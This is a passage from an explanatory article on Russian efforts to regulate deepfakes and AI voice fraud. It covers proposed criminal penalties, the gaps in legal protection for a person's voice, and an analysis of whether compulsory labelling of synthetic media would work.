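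Vedomosti reported that another bill on heavier liability for crimes involving AI and deepfakes reached the Duma on 12 August. In late September, Parlamentskaya Gazeta covered a discussion of AI and libel in which Senator Artem Sheikin was still calling for precise wording. No reports were found of any of these penalties becoming law by December.

Longer sentences may not deter many fraudsters. Online fraud has a low clear-up rate, as СПб ФИЦ РАН noted when it announced its detector, and people who expect to get away with a crime have little reason to worry about the penalty. Prosecutors would also have to prove that a neural network produced the voice or face, which is hard when nobody recorded the call.

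The law is least certain about protecting a person's voice. Article 152.1 of the Civil Code generally requires consent before anyone publishes or uses a person's image, and this is presumably one of the limits Gerasin had in mind. A cloned voice on the telephone includes no image, and no official text was found that gives the voice equivalent protection. The proposed election amendments on written consent would cover the voice, but only in campaign material.

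### Would compulsory labels help?

The argument for compulsory labelling depends on four claims.

1. **Synthetic material is common enough to matter.** *Международный опыт распознавания и маркировки ИИ-контента*, a review for Russia's interdepartmental working group on deepfakes, gives a rise from 500,000 deepfakes in 2023 to 8 million in 2025. Its sources include Sumsub and Pindrop, which sell protection against such fakes. The 2025 figure is more than 12,000 times the 627 that Dialog Regions found on the Russian internet that year, so the two counts can't be measuring the same thing, but both rose steeply.
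2. **People can't identify it unaided.** The MWS AI experiment supports this for photographs. For calls the evidence is mostly expert opinion.
3. **A label would tell them.** It would if they noticed it, understood it and saw a copy that still had it. Captions often disappear when people crop a video or film a screen.
4. **Enough of the people who make synthetic material would comply.** Film studios, advertisers and political parties have names and addresses, so a fine is a real threat to them.

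Fraudsters are an exception to the last claim, because someone already risking prison for theft won't add a caption that reveals the fake. Supporters of labelling can reply that the rule would still help honest users, who could show that they didn't mean to deceive anyone, and platforms, which could remove an unlabelled fake of a governor without first deciding whether it was satire, fraud or propaganda.

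This is a good reply for public videos, though the platform would still need the detector, with its false alarms, to establish that an unlabelled clip was synthetic. It doesn't work for private calls, so a labelling law would not have warned the woman in the Irkutsk case.

Labels could also make unlabelled fakes more convincing. If most synthetic videos carried a label, viewers might reasonably start to assume that videos without one were genuine, and the unlabelled fakes would be mainly those made to deceive. Platforms could limit the damage by labelling any video in which their software found a provider's watermark, but a fake from a downloaded model with no watermark would still go unlabelled.
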